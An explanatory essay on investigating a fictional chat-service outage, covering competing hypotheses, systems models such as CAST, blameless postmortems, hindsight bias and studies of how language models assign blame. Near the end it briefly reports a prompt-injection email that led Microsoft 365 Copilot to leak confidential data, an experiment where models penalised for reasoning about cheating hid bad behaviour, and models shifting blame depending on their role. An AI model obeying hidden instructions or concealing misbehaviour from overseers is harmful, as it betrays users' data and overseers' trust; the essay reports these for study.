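Suppose traffic surges are the most common cause of slow mornings at this company. The engineers give a surge (H1) a prior of 0.5, a cache failure (H2) 0.2 and a faulty release (H3) 0.3. They put the likelihood of tripled requests at 0.9 under H1 or H2, and at 0.6 under H3, because a faulty release would often cause trouble immediately rather than 20 minutes later. A flat user count is very unlikely under H1 and likely under H2 or H3.

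| | H1, traffic surge | H2, cache failure | H3, release causing retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of tripled requests | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of a flat user count | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.0225 | 0.1620 | 0.1440 |
| Probability at 09:20 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood of a collapsed hit rate | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability if the hit rate collapsed | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
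| Probability if it did not | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The user count nearly rules out the hypothesis that initially seemed most likely. H2 and H3 are now almost equally likely, and the missing hit rate would help decide between them. A collapsed hit rate would raise the probability of H2 to about 0.90, and a normal one would raise that of H3 to about 0.82. On these figures, the two results are about equally likely, so an engineer has good reason to get the reading.

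All the inputs are judgements rather than counts from past cache failures at this company, so it is worth changing the doubtful ones to see how the results change. For example, existing users might well be sending more messages, in which case the likelihood of a flat user count under H1 could be 0.3 instead of 0.05. The probabilities at 09:20 then become 0.31, 0.37 and 0.33, which makes H1 nearly as probable as the others. But a collapsed hit rate would still put H2 at about 0.85. The case for checking the hit rate therefore hardly depends on these guesses, even though the ranking at 09:20 depends heavily on them.

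The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, and that exactly one of the three hypotheses is true. The second assumption is doubtful, because the release could have broken the cache, and the setting changed at 08:50 isn't in the table. Priors based on past incidents are weakest when something new has happened. Hamadanian and colleagues describe a failure of an Amazon network service in Tokyo, where a protocol installed months earlier had a defect that only one customer's traffic triggered. Operators took the failing devices out of service, but the same fault appeared on others. Records of earlier incidents would not have suggested the cause.

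### The draft

Chamberlin complained that nobody can put more than one line of thought into words at a time. Heuer had the same trouble with the intelligence essay, in which alternatives make the report longer and the argument less persuasive. RAND's reviewers doubted that senior officials would retrace the reasoning behind several outcomes without a clear bottom line. A draft can deal with most of this by putting the ranking and the next action at the top and using a list for the rest. For the chat service at 09:20, it might read:

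In this draft explanation of a slow chat service, written at 09:20, the cause is not yet established. A cache failure (about 49%) and retries caused by the 08:40 release (about 44%) are almost equally likely, while a traffic surge is less likely (about 7%). These percentages are rough judgements and assume that one of the three causes is right. The dashboard shows that the service slowed and back-end requests tripled at 09:00, but the session log shows a normal number of distinct users for the time of day. The extra requests therefore probably don't come from extra users, and something inside the service is probably multiplying the work. A cache failure or retries could do this, though nobody has directly observed a cache failure or a repeated request. Cache failures are rarer here than surges or faulty releases. The release came shortly before the slowdown, but the service ran normally for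 20 minutes after it. Surges are the usual cause of a slow morning, and existing users could still be sending more messages, but the number of messages per user is unknown, as is the number of back-end requests per message. The change log also shows that a setting changed at 08:50. It is not ranked because its function is unknown, but it needs its own hypothesis if it affects the cache or the time limit on requests. The cache hit rate is missing because the query timed out, which is not a reading of zero, so the next test is to rerun the query now for 08:55 to 09:05 only. A collapsed hit rate would raise the cache failure to about 90%, and a normal one would raise the release to about 82%. A sharp rise in messages per user would make a traffic surge plausible again. If the hit rate isn't available by 09:25, the recommended fallback is to undo the release, provided the release owner confirms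 that this is safe.

An engineer in a hurry can stop after the first paragraph, which leaves room for acting on a guess. A five-minute rollback is worth trying before an hour's investigation if the guess behind it has more than a one in twelve chance of being right, and 44% is well above that. The hit rate comes first because checking it takes a minute and would show whether the rollback is likely to help.

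The rest of the explanation is for whoever takes over if the first attempt fails. Keeping observations apart from inferences lets that person reject the reasoning without collecting the facts again. The tests attached to the ranking also make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Lemay and Leblanc's *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes a similar approach for security incidents, in which each round of analysis points responders to evidence that would disprove a hypothesis.

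### When to state one cause

Sometimes a list of possible causes is unnecessary. Suppose every connection fails with a message that the service's security certificate has expired, and the certificate's end date was this morning. If expired certificates cause only one outage in a hundred, but the message appears in 99% of those outages and in one in 10,000 of the others, the probability that the certificate is to blame is about 99%. The model should name the certificate, quote the message and tell somebody to renew it. Adding two more hypotheses to look careful would make the reader doubt a settled conclusion.

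The same applies when the remaining explanations all call for the same action, at least until the service is back. It doesn't apply just because one hypothesis is ahead. A lead of 49% to 44% is close to a coin toss, and readers couldn't tell that from a draft that reported only the leading hypothesis.

Suppose the hit-rate query works at 09:23 and shows that the rate fell from 80% to 3% at 09:00. The engineer restarts the cache, the hit rate recovers, and back-end requests return to normal. The engineer can now write the update in one sentence: "The cache stopped supplying results at 09:00, and restarting it restored the service." The postmortem, though, still has to explain why the cache failed. The cache may have run out of memory, the 08:40 release may have written entries that it couldn't use, or the 08:50 setting may have caused it to discard everything. Comparing these explanations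 requires a new matrix, and the restart may have erased some of the evidence for it.

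## The case against looking for a single root cause

Suppose the engineers reproduce the cache failure on a test machine. They find that the 08:40 release tripled the size of each cache entry, so a normal morning's entries take up 60 GB instead of 20 GB. The 08:50 settings change cut the cache's memory limit from 64 GB to 30 GB to make room for another program. Either change is harmless alone, because 60 GB fits within the old limit and 20 GB fits within the new one. With both in place, the cache fills up as the morning's users arrive and discards entries before anyone needs them again. Restarting the cache helped only because the engineer had changed the limit on the running cache, so the restart restored the old limit.

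The team's postmortem template has a heading for the root cause. Someone could write "the release" or "the setting" there, since undoing either would have ended the outage, or they could write that nobody checks releases against settings. Several people who study accidents think serious failures nearly always have multiple causes, and that looking for one root cause is a mistake.

### Many small failures

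The psychologist James Reason gave this view its best-known image, the Swiss cheese model. An organisation puts several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm, and every barrier has holes. Some holes are active failures, meaning unsafe acts by people on the front line. Others are latent conditions, such as a poor design or a management decision, which can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that the crews of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia did nothing unsafe, and that both accidents resulted from decisions managers made before launch.

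*It is time to talk about people* quotes Reason's premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected". An investigator who accepts this will spend less time on the error than on why no barrier caught it.

The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that hospitals, power stations and transport networks always contain many flaws. They keep running because they have layers of defences and because staff work around the problems. A catastrophe happens when several flaws that each look minor combine. Each of these flaws is necessary, but none is sufficient alone. Cook calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" and thinks it reflects a social need to blame something specific.

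He also worries that a fix aimed at preventing the same accident often makes the system more complicated and creates new ways to fail. That accident was unlikely to happen again anyway, because the mixture of flaws keeps changing.

Dekker's handbook on human error, *The Field Guide* (2017), also attributes failures to factors that are each necessary but only jointly sufficient. The software engineer John Allspaw applied this idea to websites in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012). He thought teams oversimplify partly because engineers who are uncomfortable discussing mistakes want the investigation to end, and partly because a complicated failure is hard to keep in your head.

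### Where the investigator stops

Allspaw made a more radical claim two years later in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014). He writes that "we've 'found' a root cause when we stop looking." He thinks investigators construct causes instead of finding them, because they choose where to start asking questions and where to stop.

Allspaw's example is a Five Whys chain about a failed server. An engineer had misused an obscure subsystem because they didn't know how to use it, because nobody had trained them, because their manager didn't believe in training. You learn a lot from the chain about two people's shortcomings and almost nothing about how the engineer used the subsystem or which tests had made the code look safe. Allspaw would ask "how" questions instead, to get the engineer's own story. He also suggests trying the Five Whys on a success. If you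 ask why the service didn't fail today, no single answer seems adequate.

Allspaw quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, on why investigators stop where they do. They may reach a familiar type of event, or the first one that somebody can correct. They may lack the information to go further, and it is hard to trace a cause back "through" a person. The next step may also embarrass the organisation. In the chat service's case, "a bad release" is familiar, the memory limit is easy to correct, and no log records why the engineer chose 30 GB. If managers had refused to buy more memory, some people might prefer to stop before reaching that decision.

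A language model tracing a failure through logs will probably stop most often because it has no more evidence to follow. It also tends to work from events, and Leveson points out in slides published by the research institute SINTEF that much of what matters isn't an event. The design of an aircraft or the pressure to save money has no obvious place in a chain of events.

### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposes a different model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A thermostat, for example, controls a heater using readings from a thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees, the thermostat will overheat the room even though it is working as designed. In STAMP, a controller can be a program, a pilot or a government agency. Each one acts on something, receives feedback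 about the result, and relies on a picture of the system that may be wrong.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating accidents with this model. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, as an example. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, and the pilots had broken a rule by chatting for 40 seconds, so an investigator could easily have stopped at "pilot error".

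The analysis, by the Comair pilot Paul Nelson, lists more contributing factors. Because of construction, the taxi route no longer matched the crew's airport chart. The airport faxed a local notice to Comair, but Comair didn't include it in the crew's flight papers because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to cover local notices. The broadcast left some of them out. One tired controller was handling both tower and radar, although officials had given verbal guidance that two people should do this. The airport authority had passed its last three inspections and assumed that confused pilots would complain. Several organisations were relying on somebody else to pass on a warning or complaint.

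*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies the method to a health system that used a model to select patients for extra care. Developers had trained the model to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups claim less than their medical need would suggest, so the model scored them too low, and the Black patients it enrolled were significantly sicker than the white ones. "A biased algorithm" is a fair description, but it leaves out that doctors, administrators and developers all lacked feedback on how the model's choices were turning out, and that the doctors who were supposed to check the model showed a similar bias.

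### The chat service in five steps

**1. The investigator assembles the basic facts.** These are the loss, the hazard, the constraint that should have prevented it, and the events just before the loss, including the release and the setting. Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, counts harm to a business as a loss, so a slow chat service qualifies. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions are bad. Here the hazard is a cache too small for a normal morning, which overloads the back end. The constraint is that the cache must always have room for that morning's entries.

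The second step is to draw the control structure. Developers hand each release to an automatic tool, which installs it. An operations engineer sets the cache's limits. A monitoring team supplies the readings that all of them depend on, and managers above them set priorities and budgets. The investigator draws an arrow down for each action and an arrow up for each piece of feedback, then marks the arrows that were missing that morning, including the one for the cache's hit rate.

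**Step 3** is to ask what each controller's job was, what information it had, and why its action made sense. The answers below are invented, like the rest of the incident.

| Controller | Its job | What it had to go on | Why the action made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Keep the entries small enough for the cache | A documented limit of 64 GB | They worked out that 60 GB would fit |
| Operations engineer | Leave the cache enough memory | A graph showing 20 GB in use | A limit of 30 GB left a comfortable margin |
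| Release tool | Undo a release if the hit rate collapses within half an hour | No hit rate, because the query had timed out | Its rules count a missing reading as a pass |
| Monitoring team | Keep the readings available | A panel that had gone blank on four mornings that month and recovered each time | Other faults looked more urgent |

Engineers had a reason for the release tool's rule, which looks foolish out of context. Two years earlier, a monitoring fault had blocked an urgent security fix, so they decided that a missing reading should never hold up a release. As a result, a release could go out, and stay out, while the metric was unavailable.

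If the metric had been available, the tool would have rolled back the release soon after 09:00 and the outage would have lasted a few minutes. The missing metric made the outage longer but didn't start it. Cook's formula requires each factor to be necessary, which is too strict here, so "contributing factor" is a better term for the missing metric.

**4. Flaws in the structure as a whole.** The developers and the operations engineer both calculated correctly, but each used a number that the other was changing. The company reviews releases but not settings, so nobody was in a position to see both changes.

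Developers and operations could share one record of the cache's memory and check it before either team changes anything. The release tool could pause when a reading is missing, with an override for urgent fixes.

The restart left 60 GB of entries in a cache that holds 64 GB, so a slightly busier morning could bring the outage back without anyone changing anything. The other program also still needs its memory. A ranked list of three causes would have left this out, because it would have ended with "cache failure, confirmed" and made the restart look like the solution.

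### What a model leaves out of the timeline

This analysis depends on the four blank mornings and the two-year-old rule, which a model could easily leave out. A timeline that starts at 08:40 includes the release and the setting, but neither of those facts.

Allspaw raised this problem in a session at the online event Incident Fest, described in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026). An audience member said that AI had saved them a lot of time on incident reviews by sifting data, building the timeline and reducing the need for interviews. Allspaw asked what data the AI dismisses as unimportant. He said all timelines are "opinionated" because an author builds them from raw data, so he also asked how the AI chooses which events to include.

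He also doubted the time savings, citing a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved so much since then that we can't infer much about today's tools from the 19% slowdown, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. A review that skips the interviews also saves time by collecting less evidence.

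A fast timeline could also spoil the interviews that do take place. In 2014, Allspaw advised asking people for their story before showing them any data that might "refresh" their memory. If a model posts a neat timeline ten minutes after the outage, everyone involved will probably have read it before anyone asks them what they saw.

His colleague Beth Adele Long was more concerned with the effort of checking a model's work. Engineers know which colleagues to trust, she said, and can quickly judge a terse remark from one of them, while an AI's "wall of text" takes much longer to assess. She described most AI as "often wrong, never in doubt". She thought it could help responders understand a long incident or find the right expert to call, but would give it read-only access. She also repeated another speaker's warning that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones help it.

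A model could partly address Allspaw's objection by adding a note to its draft that says which systems it searched, over what period, and what kinds of events it left out. The note might read, "Omitted: routine logins, releases to other services, and four earlier mornings when the cache panel was blank." An engineer could read that in a few seconds and might well question the last omission. The note can't cover events that were never logged.

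When an AI agent is part of the failure, the timeline also needs to include changes to its models, prompts, tools and permissions. The abstract for Vanessa Huerta Granda's QCon San Francisco talk, *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), describes systems in which these keep changing, so a system may already be different by the time anyone acts on an investigation. If the draft doesn't record which versions were running, nobody can reconstruct them later.

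### Objections and replies

A reader named Michael replied to Allspaw's 2014 post that most companies can't fix everything, so they need a way to decide which cause to work on first. Allspaw agreed, and said that needing judgement here was "a feature, not a bug", as long as the people closest to the work take part. That is reasonable, but it means the analysis doesn't set priorities. Somebody still has to estimate how much risk each fix removes and how much work it takes. For the chat service, I expect fixing the release tool's rule to come first, because a missing reading could hide many other failures.

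It is also unclear where a systems account should end. Under the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, an investigator should add a controller only when it helps explain a control failure already in the account. This keeps out irrelevant material, but each new controller has failures that also need explaining, and the Comair analysis extends to federal budget constraints. Hopkins accepts that infinitely many conditions pass the "but for" test (the worker would not have been injured if they had stayed at home), and his simpler rule would keep those that somebody can control.

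Leveson lists almost the same rule among the arbitrary reasons for stopping an investigation. I think "arbitrary" is too harsh, since people investigate in order to change something. But what counts as controllable depends on who is asking. A manager can change the budget but an engineer can't, so the draft should state whose options it considers.

The strongest objection to such an account is that it is difficult to prove wrong. According to the same MIT notes, there is "almost always" operator error, flawed management decisions, faulty design and a problem with safety culture. Cook adds that systems that run well are also full of flaws. If so, finding a flaw after an accident is no more informative than finding a fever in Heuer's comparison. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the results of the analysis. That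 must be true of CAST too, because an investigator who looks for missing feedback will nearly always find some.

The best reply is to test each claim separately. Engineers can replay the morning on a test machine with the hit rate available and see whether the tool undoes the release. They can also look at the other four mornings when the panel was blank. If releases went out safely on all of them, the blank panel alone doesn't cause outages, though it could still prolong one. Engineers can't test "poor communication between teams" until somebody says which message was missing and what the recipient would have done with it.

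The Comair and hospital cases show what CAST can find after something has gone wrong, but not whether acting on its findings prevents later accidents better than a simpler review would.

Some of the dispute is narrower than it appears. Bill Wilson, a professional root cause investigator, complained in a comment on Allspaw's post that complexity doesn't remove cause and effect, and that his profession had long ago stopped treating human error as a root cause. Allspaw replied that he was objecting to oversimplified causality, and that he hadn't seen Wilson's kind of analysis in the software industry. Hopkins likewise finds Leveson's approach "very similar" to Reason's, although Leveson dismisses Reason's Swiss cheese model as a row of dominoes.

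### Two questions in one draft

A postmortem can test competing hypotheses against the evidence to establish what happened, then use a systems account to explain how it became possible. The hypotheses come first because a systems account can be true without explaining the outage. If a traffic surge had caused this one, everything in the table about the release tool would still be true, but it would explain nothing about that morning.

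A model's draft for the chat service might read:

> Back-end requests tripled at 09:00 because the cache was discarding entries before they could be reused. Tests reproduced this with the 08:40 release and the 08:50 memory limit together, but not with either alone. The user count was normal, so a traffic surge is unlikely. The outage was possible because the company reviews releases but not settings, so nobody compared the two changes. The release tool also counts a missing hit rate as a pass, so it did not undo the release. That probably prolonged the outage but did not start it. The cache now holds about 60 GB of its 64 GB limit, so the outage could recur on a busier day. The logs do not show why the limit was set to 30 GB or what the operations engineer expected to happen. I suggest asking the engineer before sharing this timeline with them.

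## Whether an explanation should say who was at fault

The draft postmortem for the chat service mentions the 08:50 memory limit but doesn't name the operations engineer who set it, though anyone at the company can find the name in the change log. Some readers would want the postmortem to name the engineer and judge whether they were careless, while others think such a judgment ruins an investigation.

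### The case for leaving blame out

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the rules for investigating plane crashes. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents the only objective of these investigations and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires their proceedings to be separate from the safety investigation.

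John Allspaw made a similar case for software in a 2012 essay for the online marketplace Etsy, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. An engineer whose action contributed to an outage knows what they expected, assumed and saw at the time. If they fear punishment, they will keep those details to themselves. Managers then learn less about how people really do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. Allspaw adds that the action must have made sense to the engineer, or they wouldn't have taken it. Telling them to be more careful doesn't explain why it made sense.

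Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's handbook on keeping services running, tells writers to assume that everyone had good intentions and "did the right thing with the information they had". It says this is hard because a postmortem has to identify the actions that led to the incident. A blameless explanation can still name the person involved. In 2014 a Google engineer told a company-wide meeting how a release he had pushed took down a critical service for four minutes before he undid it. He got a big round of applause and two bonuses from his peers.

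Allspaw and Google argue from experience that people report more problems when they stop fearing punishment. This is plausible, but neither measures how many more. An investigator can sensibly start by assuming good intentions, but must be able to drop that assumption, for example if someone switched off an alarm to hide a mistake.

### How the outcome distorts the verdict

Knowing how things turned out also makes it hard to assign blame fairly. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

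Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this, and in every one, students who had read the outcome rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses," and students who read that the British won thought this mattered much more than did students who read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, the 08:50 entry in a change log can stand out to someone reading it after an outage because they know the service slowed at 09:00.

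Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failed ones.

A reviewer can also mark down a decision because it ended badly, even when the reviewer knows the odds, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.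 Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven had still shown the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The effect was larger than in the original.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a crash makes it more likely that somebody ignored a warning. The reviewer should therefore find out what the decision-maker knew, because the outcome then provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

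### The case for accountability

People hurt by a failure often want to know who made the decisions that led to it, and to hold those people accountable. Courts need the same information to award damages, and regulators need it to decide whether a company can keep operating. ICAO can keep blame out of its investigations because other bodies deal with it. Many software outages never reach a court or a regulator, so if the postmortem leaves out who was responsible, perhaps no one else will determine it.

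Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, raise the concern that when an AI developer keeps its incident reports internal, outsiders can't hold it accountable, and it has little incentive to share some of what it finds.

Vague wording can also hide a decision that mattered. "Resource constraints contributed to the outage" might mean that a manager twice refused to buy more memory. It may be kind to leave out the manager's name, but the explanation should mention the refusals because they are something the company could fix.

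An engineer who knowingly disables a safety check to get home early has acted recklessly, unlike one who trusted a misleading graph.

The attempt to balance safety and accountability is usually called "just culture". David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote an influential guide to it for hospitals in 2001, sorts conduct by how the person treated the risk. Human error is an unintended slip, such as typing 30 instead of 300, and it calls for consoling the person. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose risk the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified, and it calls for coaching. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it can deserve punishment. Marx wants the response to depend on the conduct, even if luck prevented harm.

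Investigators often combine this with the substitution test, which James Reason popularised. They ask whether a colleague with the same training and information would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person would do it too.

Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that somebody has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, because an investigator can't find it in the conduct itself. Whoever draws it usually does so after the outcome is known, and often has power over the person being judged. So Dekker cares more about who draws the line than about where it goes. He prefers a restorative approach, which asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. *Reckoning With the Harm We Do* (DeVita, 2023) looks for a version of this approach in software. Allspaw's engineers likewise stay "on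 the hook" for making the company safer, which Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls "forward-looking accountability".

Fischhoff's results give Dekker some support. In the substitution test, people who know about the outage have to imagine someone who doesn't, and Fischhoff's students were bad at that. But a company could avoid this problem by showing the 08:50 memory graph to operations engineers who haven't heard about the outage and asking what limit they would set. If most choose something near 30 GB, it's hard to call the original choice careless. Someone would still have to decide how many engineers must agree and what happens if they don't, which is Dekker's point.

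### What experiments on language models show

Few studies have directly tested whether hindsight makes language models blame people unfairly in incident reports. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

Models seem to have trouble ignoring what they know. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) told models to reason as if it were an earlier date and found that later events still often influenced the models' answers. To get a fair judgement of a past decision, leaving the outcome out of the prompt is probably safer than asking the model to disregard it.

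In one comparison in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models diagnosed 73.5% of cases correctly when they could see the whole case, but only 33.1% when they had to gather the evidence as they went. It is therefore unfair for a model to read the complete file and then fault a doctor for missing what the file makes obvious, though the gap isn't a bias in itself.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports the best recent test of outcome bias. It used eleven models, most of them current, and invented tasks that each offered a choice of two tools, one with a much better record than the other. In a scripted earlier run, an agent picked the better tool, which failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run.

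After reading the lesson, the model chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the records stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, the failures could reasonably suggest that the better tool was now broken. Bad luck clearly affected the later choices of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, while the Claude and GPT models showed little or no effect.

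Nakayashiki also told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, which lowered the rate to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. This matters for files of lessons like the one Claude keeps at Anthropic, where a reasonable decision that ended badly could lead to a rule against making it again.

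Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that is more directly about blame. They repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Models have changed a lot since then, so the effect may be a different size in current ones.

Who a model blames can also depend on the role it has been given. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 deliberately ambiguous accounts of failures. They showed each account to a model twice, casting it once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside auditor, and made it choose between a fault in the agent and an external cause. In 23 of the 100 failures involving two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed an external cause when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was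 the auditor. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 31. Only the role changed between the two showings, so only the role could explain a consistent difference.

When the failure involved a human user instead, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both positions in 94 of 100 cases. This suggests that a model may accept blame too readily when the other party is a person, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was wrong, because none of these cases had a right answer.

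*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents running on Llama 3.3, an older model, were less biased than people in taking credit for successes and blame for failures in a two-player game. The agents gave the middle answer on the scale 74% of the time, so some of this apparent fairness may just be reluctance to judge.

### The change at 08:50

At 09:20 on the morning of the outage, the main evidence against the engineer is that they changed a setting ten minutes before the slowdown. That is weak evidence. Suppose the company's engineers make 40 changes to settings, at random times, in a ten-hour working day. About half of all ten-minute periods would contain at least one change. Even if settings never caused outages, about half of outages would therefore come within ten minutes after a change. Finding a recent change should at most double the odds that a setting caused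 the outage.

Timing is more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them, because a change made after a slowdown began can't have started it. Models can miss this, though. In a test described in *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, several overlooked a contradiction in the order of events, and some recommended stopping a medicine that couldn't have caused the patient's cough.

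The case is much stronger once the tests have shown that the failure needs both changes. The setting then belongs in the explanation, but the tests still say nothing about whether the engineer was careless. For that, the model needs to reconstruct what they could have known at 08:50:

> At 08:50 an operations engineer lowered the cache's memory limit from 64 GB to 30 GB. The memory graph then showed 20 GB in use. The 08:40 release had tripled the size of new entries, but the cache did not fill up until the morning's users arrived. The developers expected the cache to need 60 GB, but I found no record that they told operations. I also found no rule that required either team to check the other's changes. In tests, neither change alone caused the failure. The engineer has not yet explained why they chose 30 GB.

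The draft gives the engineer's role instead of their name because readers don't need the name to understand the failure or fix it. In a small team, the role may still identify the person, so the rest of the wording matters more. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find wording that biases readers, lists "they should have known" among the signs of hindsight bias. It doesn't count using later knowledge as bias if the writer acknowledges that people were uncertain at the time.

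If the company had a rule that engineers must check recent releases before changing a limit, the model should quote the rule and state whether the engineer followed it. It should also look at how often other engineers follow it, because disciplining one person won't fix much if almost everyone skips the check.

### When someone wants a culprit, or wants one hidden

If a manager asks the model, "Who broke the site?", it should explain that the release and the memory limit together caused the failure, and say which team made each change. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, since the manager can read the change log. If the manager is entitled to see the names and needs them, the model can point to the log entries. But it shouldn't call anyone careless without knowing what that person knew.

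If the manager is considering discipline, the model can list what information is missing, starting with the engineer's own account. It can also suggest handling discipline separately from the postmortem, as ICAO requires for legal proceedings and accident investigations. Otherwise people may become less willing to talk to the investigators.

The manager may already suspect someone, and models can be bad at setting an accusation aside. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each did one job and filed a report, in which they could suggest where a fault had begun. Another model, the auditor, then read the reports and named the step where the fault had entered. In one set of runs, when none of the agents had suggested the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time. When given the original documents instead of the reports, the auditor found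 the right step 60.3% of the time.

Deleting the agents' suspicions from the reports but keeping their observations raised the 4.1% accuracy to 45.2%. But when one of the agents had suggested the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. An accusation can be useful evidence, so ignoring it altogether would be a mistake. A model could first examine the logs without the manager's theory and then check the theory against them.

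A team leader might make the opposite request out of kindness, asking the model to leave out the settings change because the engineer is new and already upset. The model can leave out the name and any criticism, but it can't explain the failure without the change, because the tests show that the release didn't cause it alone. If the explanation left out the change, readers would fix only the release, and somebody could lower the memory limit again next month.

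The same applies if a manager asks the model to leave out their own refusal to buy more memory, assuming the evidence shows it contributed. A notice to customers can be much shorter than the postmortem and still be honest. For example, it could say "Two changes combined to overload our service", which is true even though it leaves out almost everything. The model should decline to write "A hardware fault overloaded our service", because that is false.

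### When an AI system is a suspect

Suppose an AI agent had lowered the memory limit, and the company asks the same model to draft the postmortem. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause.

System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools. In this case, the agent might have instructions to free up memory wherever it can. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings, such as a memory graph that doesn't yet show the effect of the release. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The agent might have seen the release notes but failed to connect larger entries with the memory limit.

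Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults that people can observe in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The three kinds of cause have different fixes. For example, the developer can change the instructions, and the company can give the agent information about releases.

It can be hard to tell which cognitive error occurred. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential information. The public reports showed that its safeguards had missed the attack, but not whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and records of changes to the defences.

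When an investigator asks an agent why it acted as it did, the answer will probably be fluent, but it's weak evidence. In a new session, the model has only the records of the earlier run that someone gives it, so it must infer a motive from them, much as another reader would. It also does this with the outcome already known. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, telling a model that it had done the work sometimes changed what it blamed.

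The reasoning the agent wrote before acting is better evidence because the outcome couldn't have influenced it. But it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide bad behaviour. So the draft should quote what the agent wrote and did, and call any motive an inference.

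Rerunning the task can test that inference. Investigators could run the same version of the agent 20 times with the original information and 20 times with a clear warning that the cache would soon need 60 GB. If the agent lowers the limit in 18 of the first 20 runs but only one of the second 20, the missing information probably mattered, regardless of how the agent explains its choice.

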